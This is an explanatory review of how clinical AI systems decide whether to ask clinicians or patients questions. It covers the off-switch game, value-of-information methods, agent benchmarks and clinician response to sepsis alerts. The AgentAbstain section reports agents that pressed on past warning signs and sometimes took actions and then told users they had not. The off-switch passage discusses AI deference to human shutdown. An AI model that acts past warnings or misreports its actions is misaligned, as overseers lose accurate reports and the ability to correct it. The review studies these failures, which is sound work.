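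Software for assistance games is at an early stage. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that a few earlier experiments used small grid worlds, around ten or fewer possible goals, and unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) says that solving such games while a system is running is still generally impractical, but it gives an exact method for games in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. Asking one question and getting a full answer is close to that case.

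### Why deferring pays

A second paper by the same group, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), asks when a machine of this kind would let a person overrule it. The robot has three choices. It can act at once, it can switch itself off, or it can announce what it intends to do and wait while the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Let U be the action's value to the human, with switching off worth 0, and let π(U) be the probability that the human allows the action. The gain from waiting is

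Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average under the robot's belief. The first term is the value of leaving the choice to the human. The second is the value of the robot's better option without the human.

The sedation example fits if holding the dose counts as 0. Lowering it is worth either 6 or −50, the benefit and harm from the previous section. The average is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 50 = −10.8, so a system that could not consult anyone would hold the dose. A clinician who knows the goal would allow the change only on the seven mornings in ten when it is right. The gain from waiting for the clinician is therefore 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, the same as the value of perfect information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out this parallel.

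With such a clinician, the gain from deferring is positive whenever the system assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. A system with no doubt gains nothing by deferring, and loses if the clinician ever makes a mistake. This is the paper's argument for building machines that remain uncertain about their objectives.

The paper states that this argument assumes the human is effective at choosing actions that match their own preferences. If the human's choice has nothing to do with the goal, deferring is never better than the best of the other options. Suppose a busy clinician confirms seven in ten proposals without reading any. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × (−10.8), or about −7.6, and the system should hold the dose without asking. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

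The assumption is harder to meet in a hospital than in the game, where the person who controls the switch is also the person whose preferences count. On the ward, a clinician usually controls the switch but the preferences that count are the patient's, so the clinician must know the patient's goal as well as act on it. This is easy for the noon operation, because the surgeon and the intensive care doctor made the plan themselves. For resuscitation, the evidence above suggests that the doctor's choice may match the patient's goal only about half the time, and a system that defers to the doctor repeats the doctor's errors.

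The game also has only one human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, extends it to several people with different preferences and finds that impossibility results from voting theory apply. People may have a reason to misrepresent what they want, although the incentive weakens if misleading the robot has a downside for them. A surgeon who expected the software to compromise could exaggerate the danger of waking the patient. So when the system detects a real disagreement, it should escalate it rather than work out a compromise, because nobody has given it the authority to weigh one doctor's goal against another's.

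### Choosing which preference to ask about

Patients often have too many relevant preferences for anyone to ask about all of them. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) shows how to choose which ones to ask about. Its test case is prenatal diagnosis. Chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis can both detect conditions such as Down's syndrome, and both raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling can be done earlier and is more accurate, but it carries the higher risk. The woman decides which test to have, if any, and after the result whether to continue the pregnancy.

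The model has 108 possible outcomes, such as "no test, birth of a baby with Down's syndrome". Researchers usually measure how much a person values an outcome with a standard gamble. They ask the person to imagine having a health problem and being offered a pill that will either cure it or cause a painless death. They then change the probability of a cure until the person finds it hard to choose whether to take the pill. If that happens when the chance of a cure is 80%, the health problem has a utility of 0.8, where 1 is the best outcome and 0 the worst. Repeating this for dozens of outcomes would take hours. Some clinicians avoided the problem by recommending testing to every woman over 35, although Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended heavily on how the woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

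Their program starts from what is known about other women. It treats a new patient's utilities as uncertain quantities and takes its initial belief about them, the prior, from a database of utilities that earlier patients have given. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the best plan of tests and decisions, using the average utilities under the current belief.
2. Estimate how much the patient would lose, on average, if the program recommended that plan now. To do this, the program draws many possible sets of utilities from its belief and compares the plan with the best plan for each set.
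3. If the expected loss is below a limit set in advance, stop and recommend the plan.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information, update the belief and return to the first step.

Each question asks the woman to choose between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with a stated probability of the best. Her answer shows only whether her utility for the certain outcome is above or below that probability. Suppose amniocentesis is the better choice if her utility for an outcome is above 0.6, and no test is better if it is below. A question at 0.6 identifies the better choice whichever way she answers, while a "below" answer at 0.9 may not. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable probability to ask about is always one at which two plans are equally good, so the program has only a limited number of questions to compare.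 After an answer, it often moves to a different outcome without finding the exact utility of the first.

The test used utilities from 51 pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. The program learned its prior from four-fifths of the women and then advised the rest, using the utilities they had already given as answers to its questions. The table shows the results for two stopping limits, with ranges covering different ages of the mother.

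| Stopping limit | Average number of questions | Average loss (0 to 1 scale) | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

A handful of questions was usually enough, but some women needed 16. The program also tended to overestimate the loss from stopping, so it was more likely to ask too many questions than too few. The worst case under the looser limit was a loss of 0.28, which is serious because it is more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best.

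The experiment was small, and no woman was given the shortened interview. The program treated each answer as exact, looked only one question ahead and ignored the effort of answering, although Chajewska and colleagues say that effort would be easy to include. The main idea does not depend on these details. A later paper, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that a good decision rarely requires full knowledge of someone's preferences, because some of them concern outcomes that cannot happen in the case at hand.

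### Should patients set the threshold?

Patients' preferences can also help set the threshold for acting. Many diagnostic programs estimate the probability of a disease and recommend follow-up when it passes a fixed level, which the programmers often choose. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher then at Stanford, and colleagues in radiology and philosophy object that this applies one view of the risks to every patient. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes their alternative. Before the examination, the patient completes a short survey about risk, including whether surgical complications from treating a harmless tumour would be preferable to missing a cancer. The doctor sees the program's probability as well as its recommendation, and sets the threshold with the patient's attitudes in mind.

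The article suggests a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment and a lower one for a patient who most fears a missed cancer. By the formula in the previous section, a 90% threshold means that the patient considers unnecessary follow-up nine times as bad as missing the chance to treat a real cancer. A survey would need to check whether a patient who ticks "I prefer to avoid surgery" has a preference that strong.

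Stanford HAI reports that patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected any approach that excluded the doctor, even one in which the software applied the patient's own threshold. The evidence seems to be a survey rather than focus groups. The data set record, *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2021), describes responses from members of advocacy groups linked to those two universities and Johns Hopkins. People who join such groups have probably thought more about their care than most patients. But participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, which did use focus groups, also wanted clinicians to keep oversight of AI, while recognizing that it could make diagnosis more accurate.

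Patients differ in how much follow-up they want. *Patients Support AI as Radiologist Backup in Screening Mammography*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a survey in which women with a close relative who had had breast cancer were more likely to ask for additional reviews of their scans.

Surveying patients in advance is useful in intensive care because they may be asleep when the system raises a query. A patient due for major surgery can say the week before how much a period of distress on the ventilator would matter compared with an extra day of sedation, and the answer will be in the record. Patients admitted as emergencies can't be surveyed in advance.

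### Are stated preferences stable enough to use?

A serious objection to asking is that if people's stated preferences vary with the day or the wording of the question, their answers reflect when and how they were asked rather than a stable preference. Chajewska and colleagues concede much of this. Different methods of measuring utility give very different results for the same person, many people answer inconsistently even after training, and the result of a standard gamble depends on the order in which the probabilities are presented.

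*Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect* followed hospital patients after a trial in which some doctors used a checklist to discuss code status and others talked to patients as usual. About 12% of patients in each group later changed their code status. In the checklist group, 9.2% went from refusing resuscitation to accepting it and 2.7% went the other way, compared with 5.1% and 7.3% in the usual-conversation group. The way doctors first asked may therefore have influenced the direction of later changes, although part of the difference could reflect how many patients in each group had refused at the start.

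These results also show that close to nine in ten patients kept the same code status. At a Swedish hospital, *Do-Not-Attempt-Cardiopulmonary-Resuscitation (DNACPR) decisions in patients admitted through the emergency department* found a change during the stay in 4.5% of 2,798 admissions with a recorded decision. The much higher rate in Auriemma and colleagues' study comes from patients who were close to death, followed for up to a year, and most of them moved towards comfort. That looks more like a response to illness than random answering. An answer about goals can become outdated, so the system should ask again after a major change in the patient's condition.

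Patients' preferences are also worth asking about even if they change when patients learn more. The *BMJ* article cites a trial in Toronto in which 58% of patients with stable angina preferred surgery after using a decision aid, compared with 75% of those without one. The preferences of patients without the aid were real but based on poor information. Questions about goals should therefore come after an explanation of the options, which is another reason for a clinician to ask them.

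The objection that measurement is unreliable is harder to answer, but a system that selects questions by their value needs less precision than the objection assumes, because it only has to determine which side of a threshold the patient is on. People answer most reliably when the choice is far from the point at which they would be indifferent. In the prenatal test, the first question was on average 0.41 away from that point on a scale of 0 to 1, but the third was only 0.13 away, so the later answers deserve less trust. A better program would use each answer to update its estimate instead of treating the answer as fact.

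A system that doesn't ask still acts on a preference, which comes from the doctor or the programmer, and the figures of 71% and 7% show how far a doctor's idea of a patient's preference can be from the patient's own. The objection still holds for patients whose real preference is close to the threshold, because the wording of a question could decide their treatment. Asking the question in two different ways would show whether it does. If the answers conflict, the clinician and the patient need to talk.

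## How do AI agents decide whether to ask, and how well do they do it?

Doctors had software that ranked its questions by value of information long before language models existed. One such program, Pathfinder, helped pathologists diagnose disease from tissue samples. Some of today's agents do much the same calculation, but they use a language model's probability estimates where Pathfinder used a human expert's.

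### Pathfinder

Researchers at Stanford University and the University of Southern California began work on Pathfinder in 1983. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes the program, which covers more than 60 lymph node diseases, from passing infections to lethal cancers. It uses more than 130 features that a pathologist might observe, most of them under a microscope.

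In one example, a pathologist enters three observations about the follicles, the round clusters of immune cells in the sample. Pathfinder lists the diseases that still fit, with a probability for each. The pathologist then asks for a suggestion, and Pathfinder recommends looking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. These cells are prominent, and only the early phase of AIDS fits all four observations. Pathfinder also draws a small chart of how each possible finding would change the relative probability of the two leading diseases, so the pathologist can see why the question matters.

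Pathfinder ranks the features the pathologist has not yet reported by their net value of information, and suggests making the diagnosis when none has a positive net value. Like most later systems, it looks only one question ahead.

The calculation needs a single scale for a missed cancer, an unnecessary course of antibiotics and the price of a laboratory test. Pathfinder's designers used the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Bharat Nathwani, the project's pathology expert, said how much he would pay to avoid various small risks of death, which came to about $20 per micromort. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, that inconvenience counted as 5 micromorts. Other people would give other figures, but designers can use this method to put very different harms and costs on one scale.

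Pathfinder suggests observations but doesn't recommend a diagnosis. When its designers replaced one patient's utilities with another's, the best diagnosis could change significantly, but the suggested observations changed little, even with crude utilities that only separated benign diseases from malignant ones. This was an informal check, but it suggests a system may be able to choose a sensible question before anyone has agreed on exact utilities.

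Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, tested the program on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A community pathologist examined the slides and entered what she saw, and she could look at the program's suggestions when she was unsure what to enter next. An early version of Pathfinder, which treated the features as independent, matched the reference diagnosis in 47 cases. A later version, which allowed for links between features, matched it in 50.

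Nathwani supplied the program's probabilities, and the reference standard was his own reading of the pathologist's list. The test therefore measures how well Pathfinder reproduced his reasoning more than how often the diagnosis was right. A separate study compared the two versions with the patients' true diseases. In that study, a non-specialist's mistakes in recognising features completely hid the advantage of the version with the better calculation.

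### The rules now in use

Agents built on language models use several rules to decide when to stop asking.

| Rule | The system keeps asking until | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | It has asked that many questions | The number |
| Model's own judgement | The language model, told to ask if it needs to, chooses to answer | An instruction |
| Confidence threshold | The model's stated confidence in its best answer reaches a set level | The level, tuned for each task |
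| Information gain | No question would reduce uncertainty, or it reaches a limit | A limit |
| Value of information | No question is worth more than it costs | Utilities and a cost per question |

Only the last rule accounts for what happens if the system is wrong. It also requires the most work from the designer and depends on the language model producing reasonable probabilities.

### Choosing from a known list

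In the method of Dong and colleagues, the designers give the system a list of possible answers, such as 15 diseases. The system then repeats these steps:

1. The language model reads the conversation so far and gives each disease a probability.
2. The model writes five yes/no questions that might narrow the list.
3. For each question, the model predicts how a patient with each disease would answer. The program weights these predictions by the probabilities of the diseases to get the chance of a "yes".
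4. The program adds each imagined answer to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities again.
5. From these estimates, the program works out each question's net value, as in the sedation example. If the highest is above zero, the system asks that question and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it commits to a diagnosis.

The method works while the system is running, so it needs no extra training. It was tested on four tasks, which were guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing a patient from a doctor-patient conversation, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping online from an incomplete request. Dong and colleagues combined the first two into one score. The published figures correspond to ten animal games at 1 point each plus one diagnosis at 10 points, minus the points deducted for questions. The table shows the results for the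 language model GPT-4.1.

| Rule | Correct diagnoses | Questions per diagnosis | Combined score, cost 0.01 | Combined score, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model's own judgement | 53% | 6.3 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Confidence threshold (90%, the best level) | 65% | 6.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Ten questions | 78% | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Twenty questions (ten for a diagnosis) | 78% | 10 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
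| Value of information | 78% | 8 | 14.14 | 9.07 |

In the diagnosis task, the value-of-information system matched the accuracy of always asking ten questions, and it needed two fewer. The confidence threshold did worse because it stopped too soon. In one case, after nine questions, the model was 90% confident in irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. A 90% threshold would have ended the conversation there. The value of another question was still 0.70, far above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so the value-of-information system continued and reached the correct diagnosis, constipation, after 13 questions. In an animal guessing game, the same system correctly guessed "alpaca" after eight questions, at only 55% confidence. The threshold system would have continued to question 17 before making the same guess.

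Dong and colleagues report that their method, value of information, matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They seem to count narrow losses as matches, because twenty questions scored slightly higher than value of information at the lower cost (14.40 against 14.14). The largest reported margin, 1.36 points, is for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a second table in the paper gives different scores for that model, with a margin of only 0.26 at the same cost. It is safer to conclude that the method does about as well as a well-tuned rule without needing to be tuned. This is useful in a hospital, where a tuned rule would need a separate threshold for every ward and decision.

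The two clear defeats matter more for clinical use, and both came when the penalty for asking was high. At a penalty of 0.10 per question, Gemini scored 1.38 with value of information and 2.28 with a tuned threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96 with value of information, while a system that never asked scored 0. A system with accurate probabilities should not do worse on average than one that never asks, because it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. Gemini must therefore have overestimated the value of some answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate in the animal game but less so in diagnosis. If interrupting a clinician is highly disruptive, a hospital would be using the method under the conditions where it performed worst.

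### When nobody supplies the list

A list of 15 diseases is easy to write down, but the possible goals of a care team are not. REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, has a language model write the list itself. In the version for answering ambiguous questions, it works as follows:

1. The model writes five plausible interpretations of what the user wants, in ordinary sentences. It can keep, change or drop them as the conversation continues.
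2. A second prompt scores each interpretation from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each interpretation in mind would give.
4. After each simulated answer, the model revises the weights, drafts a response and scores the draft against every interpretation.
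5. The program takes the best question's average score, minus its cost, and compares it with the score for responding now. The system asks only if asking scores higher.

In the sedation example, the first two steps might produce three interpretations: the team wants the patient awake (0.7), deeply asleep until an operation (0.2), or deeply asleep for gentle ventilation of failing lungs (0.1). With the same utilities as before, the query "Should this patient stay deeply sedated this morning?" is worth 4.2 points. The query "Is there an operation today?" is worth nothing because the system would hold the dose whatever the answer. Even a "no" raises the probability of "awake" only to 0.875, just under the threshold of 0.89.

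Now suppose the model's list omits the lungs and assigns the whole 0.3 to the operation. The query about the operation then appears to be worth 4.2 points as well. The system asks it, gets the answer "no", concludes that the team wants the patient awake and lowers the dose. If the lung problem is the reason on one morning in ten, this policy scores 5.0 on average, less than the 5.8 the system would get by holding the dose without asking. An incomplete list of goals can therefore make a narrow question look valuable and its answer look conclusive. A query that covers all the reasons for deep sedation is safer, because it gives the right result even if the list is incomplete.

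Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household tasks, where an agent prepares meals in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. Each simulated user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the share the agent satisfies. REVOIR scored 56% when it had no examples of the user and 59% when it had some. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned on examples of the task scored 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked.

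These figures are for the version of REVOIR whose instructions included descriptions of example users. Without those descriptions, it scored 50–52%, about the same as the agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. Asking more questions did not help much in either case, although the agents may also have differed in how well they used the answers. The best version still missed more than 40% of the preferences. The preferences were about breakfast, but the task is closer to goal uncertainty than diagnosis is, because the missing information is what someone wants.

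### When the user can correct a mistake

In most tests of asking, the conversation ends when the system acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran their question-answering test with users who could reject a wrong answer and explain what they had meant. In that setting, REVOIR counts the information from a possible correction as part of the value of acting now. It estimates the chance of a correction from its own uncertainty, so if the most likely interpretation has a weight of 0.7, it sets that chance at 30%.

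Asking is less attractive when users can correct the system. Every question takes the user's attention, but a correction is needed only when the system has guessed wrong, and both give the system similar information. With a small language model and the most generous allowance for long messages, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When users could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. A version that followed information gain still asked more than eight questions, because it kept asking until its uncertainty was low, whether or not its answer would improve.

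How this result applies depends on the system's level of autonomy. At level A2, a clinician sees the drafted order before it takes effect and can correct a mistake before it harms the patient, so the system may not need to send a separate query first. At A3, the correction comes after the pump setting has changed, and possibly after the patient has woken. The calculation also depends on someone noticing the mistake. If a clinician confirms a drafted order without reading it, the system receives no correction and may treat the order as right.

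### Agents without an explicit rule

In most agents, a language model reasons in text and then either asks or acts, without calculating the value of a question. Many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model produces before it replies. More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions about when to ask.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the request as they have interpreted it. The study used small, inexpensive models, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

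Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could avoid asking a question by answering for each possible meaning. When a user asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* without saying which version, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television productions. With some reasoning turned on, its direct answers scored higher than those of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. An advisory system can likewise tell a clinician, "If there is an operation today, keep the dose; if not, consider lowering it." A system that controls the pump has to choose one dose, so it can't cover both cases this way.

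Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, measured more directly whether agents stop when they should. They built 263 pairs of almost identical tasks in simulated software environments, with one task in each pair containing a reason not to go ahead. In one example, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing from it. In the version where it should stop, the file gives the year as 2024 but the official register gives it as 2025. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the task it should complete and either refuses or asks for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random scores at most 25%.

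The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the agents were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. They did worst when the reason to stop was conflicting evidence, passing 28% of pairs, and best when it was a missing tool, passing 67%.

For a clinical system, the way the agents failed is more worrying than the averages. On tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, a tool had already given the agent the warning sign in 74% of the failures, and the agent carried on. Several models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all the tasks where they should have stopped, agents took the action and then told the user they had not. A clinician who received such a message about a pump would have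 no reason to check it.

The agents also took little account of the stakes. They declined or asked in 63.0% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending money or deleting a file, and in 62.0% of those that only required a report. A system that based its decisions on the value of information would generally stop more often before an action it could not undo.

Newer models are not necessarily better at stopping. Across successive versions, the Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping. AgentAbstain counts a refusal and a question as the same result, so it does not measure how often an agent asks a useful question.

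An agent could score perfectly on this test and still fail to ask in the sedation example. Every test task in which the agent should stop contains a sign that something is wrong, but the record on the morning of the noon operation contains none. Even the most careful reading of that record would not prompt a query.

### Questions from a map of medical knowledge

Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, take part of the decision about whether to ask away from the language model. Their example of an ambiguous request is "What should I take for a headache?" The wording is clear, but the right answer depends on whether the person is pregnant, takes a blood thinner or has liver disease.

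The system uses a knowledge graph, here a database of links between diseases and their symptoms. It finds up to eight diseases that fit the symptoms in the patient's message and gives them equal weight. It then asks about the symptom that would reduce the uncertainty most. A "yes" removes every disease not linked to that symptom, and a "no" removes every disease that is. The system stops when one disease has a probability above 0.95, when no question would help, or after five questions. A language model puts the questions into plain words but does not choose them.

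Abbasian and colleagues tested the effect of asking questions in 1,034 cases from computer-generated patient records, with about half of each patient's symptoms hidden. Five language models put the exact diagnosis first in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases after the questions, compared with 0.6% to 11.0% without them. Having the model rephrase the message made little difference, since rephrasing adds no facts.

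The gain is large, but the comparison overstates it. More than two-thirds of the cases were viral sinusitis, viral pharyngitis or bronchitis, and a program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have been right 29% of the time. The gap was much smaller for identifying the broad type of disease, at 89–91% with questions and 75–84% without. So the questions mostly helped to separate similar illnesses, which may not change the treatment. Because the system chooses questions by information gain, it does not favor those that would change the treatment.

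The rule for removing diseases also depends on perfect answers. If a patient forgets a symptom, or has the disease without that symptom, the system discards the correct diagnosis and cannot bring it back. In the test, the answers came from the complete record, so patients never forgot anything.

A second test asked whether a particular food was safe for a patient with an undisclosed condition, such as diabetes or an allergy. The system scored higher than direct answering on the main measure for four of the five models. But according to the paper's methods section, the models answering directly already had the patient's condition in their instructions, so the result does not show how much asking questions helped.

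### Who answered the questions?

These tests share a weakness in that real people rarely answered the questions. Dong and colleagues report no human participants. In the knowledge-graph study, a program looked up each answer in the hidden part of the record. AgentAbstain ends when the agent stops, so nobody replies.

In the tests of REVOIR, another language model played the user. To check how realistic it was, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read the conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations, but would have rejected only eight of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated user does.

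The researchers also tested REVOIR with an inattentive user, who answered a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and as many as nine in ten in a further test. REVOIR's answers held up well. But even this user replied at once. After such a reply the system knows to carry on, but when a message goes unanswered, it cannot tell whether the clinician has seen the query, is looking for the answer or has gone home.

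The burden of answering a question is also simpler in these tests than in a hospital. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, and acknowledge that mental effort is harder to model than that. REVOIR's question-answering test bases its penalty on word count, excluding the first 100 words the user reads and the first 50 the user writes. A six-word question to a surgeon in the middle of an operation would therefore carry no penalty. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) comes closer to conditions on a ward, because it models an agent that works on other tasks while it waits for a person with limited attention.

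The simulated users also always knew what they wanted. A nurse asked about the goal of sedation may not know it and may have to find the doctor who does.

Research with practising clinicians has mostly studied systems that advise. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, an AI system gave clinicians information while they decided on treatment, but did not ask them anything. A moderate risk score helped some clinicians decide what to find out next, and clinicians very often rejected the system's proposed treatment plans.

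Of the question-asking systems discussed here, Pathfinder came closest to being tested with a practising doctor. The community pathologist used it on real cases and could act on its suggestions. But she was unusually well prepared, because she had recently trained with Nathwani and knew most of the program's terms. She also looked at the suggestions only when she wanted them, so the program never had to interrupt her or wait for a reply.

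## Do clinicians answer, and how quickly?

The sedation query is worth 4.2 points only if a clinician answers it correctly and immediately. Software has asked doctors questions since the 1970s, but some early programs never came into routine use because answering their questions took too long. Clinicians now reply to nine in ten alerts from one hospital sepsis system, but to about one in ten from others.

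### The first programs to question doctors

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. To get its advice, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to questions. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a paper by MYCIN's developers, reports that many of the questions asked for laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The program ran on a research machine, and when that machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. The developers thought highly of MYCIN's decisions, but they never put it into routine use because they expected doctors to reject it.

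Part of the difficulty was that MYCIN controlled the conversation. Its developers wanted to avoid having it interpret free English, so they made it work backwards from its possible conclusions and ask for each fact it needed. Doctors could usually reply in one or two words, but a doctor who knew the crucial fact from the start had to wait for the program to ask about it. On the morning of the noon operation, a program built like this might ask the intensive care doctor about blood pressure and oxygen before asking about the surgeon's plan.

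INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program that diagnosed problems across general internal medicine, took even longer. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) puts a typical case at 60 to 90 minutes of the clinician's time. The clinician had to translate the patient's findings into the program's list of 5,000 terms, enter them, and watch while the program slowly worked through the case.

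Two of the developers, Miller and Masarie (1990), rejected this design in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. They argue that doctors had not widely accepted diagnostic programs partly because early developers chose too ambitious a model, the "Greek Oracle", in which the doctor supplies the facts and the machine gives the diagnosis. Miller recalls the team realising that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, so few need a machine to take over the whole problem. The program's successor, Quick Medical Reference, instead let the doctor ask a narrow question, such as which findings would best confirm a suspected case of lupus, and answered within seconds or a few minutes.

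Relying on doctors to ask for help also has a weakness, because they don't always know when they need it. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* cites a trial of Isabel, a diagnostic program that doctors had to choose to consult. Junior doctors in children's clinics sought and read its advice only about 2% of the time. In the sedation example, nobody on the unit knows that the software is about to act without information about the operation. Nobody would think to provide it, so the software has to ask.

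MYCIN's developers found a better arrangement in their next program, ONCOCIN, which Stanford's cancer clinic began to use on a limited scale in May 1981. The clinic's doctors already filled in a paper form at each chemotherapy visit, and ONCOCIN put the same form on a screen. Doctors could complete it in any order and leave anything blank except the white cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiotherapy, which determine whether the treatment is safe to give. The program worked out its recommendation while the doctor was still typing, and the whole session took five to seven minutes.

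ONCOCIN shows that doctors will answer questions that replace work they would have done anyway. Miller (1994) calls it common wisdom that diagnostic systems do best where other hospital computers already collect the data. Software that reads the electronic record has largely removed the typing that made MYCIN impractical, and the sedation query is a single question. But MYCIN's users would have been sitting at the terminal when the questions appeared, whereas a system that monitors patients continuously has to reach a clinician who is doing something else.

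### A sepsis system that gets answers

Most of the evidence on whether clinicians reply comes from sepsis-detection software, because many hospitals use it and it logs each response. The most successful example is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University, which calculates each patient's risk from the record and flags those who may be developing sepsis. A clinician can then open the alert, see the reasons for it and enter whether the patient has sepsis. Because it asks for an answer, TREWS is closer to a query than most sepsis alerts, although it asks about a medical fact rather than a goal.

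*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) summarises two years of use of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, in five hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They never evaluated the other 11%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

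In the sedation example, suppose the system sends its query at seven about an awakening trial at eight, and holds the dose unless it hears otherwise. If holding the dose for that hour does no harm and every answer is right, the value of the query is 4.2 points multiplied by the chance of an answer within the hour. At the TREWS rate of 53%, that is 2.2 points. Asking carries a penalty of 1 point, so the query is worth sending if clinicians answer more than about 24% of queries in time.

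A late answer also matters less for a sepsis alert than for the sedation query. A warning that arrives several hours before the patient becomes seriously ill is still useful if the doctor reads it in the second hour, but an answer at ten is too late for that day's eight o'clock trial.

Henry and colleagues' interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals, a community hospital with 285 beds, may help explain why clinicians answered TREWS so often. Most could not explain how the machine learning behind the alerts worked, but they did not see this as an obstacle. All of them preferred TREWS to the rule-based alert it had replaced. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it told doctors to reorder a blood test each time they opened the chart, even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. Repeating an alert after clinicians have answered it can teach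 them not to reply.

The developers of TREWS also held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ failure, so that a doctor could check at the bedside whether it was right. Clinicians could question the design and adjust the alerts' sensitivity for their own unit. One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see", which is the reason to ask about an unrecorded plan. All the interviews took place at one hospital where the system was already a success, so we can't tell from them which of these features mattered most.

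For patients with sepsis who had not yet had antibiotics ordered, the logs suggest that emergency department clinicians were about 22% more likely than others to evaluate an alert within three hours. So were clinicians who had recently evaluated another alert. Both figures are adjusted for other differences between the cases. Clinicians were less likely to answer in time if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. The patient's condition made little difference, though clinicians answered more often for patients over 70.

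The emergency department's lead in answering alerts may not carry over to a sedation system. Emergency doctors return to the computer constantly and see most of the first sepsis alerts, so they get used to answering them. An intensive care doctor who receives one query a week would have neither advantage.

### Do patients do better when clinicians answer?

HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* summarises the study of patient outcomes by Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals during the study. The analysis covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before anyone had started antibiotics. The in-hospital death rate was lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 3.3 percentage points, or 18.7% in relative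 terms, which implies death rates of roughly 14.3% with confirmation within three hours and 17.6% without.

A likely reason is earlier treatment. At the same hospitals, the typical time from the alert to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

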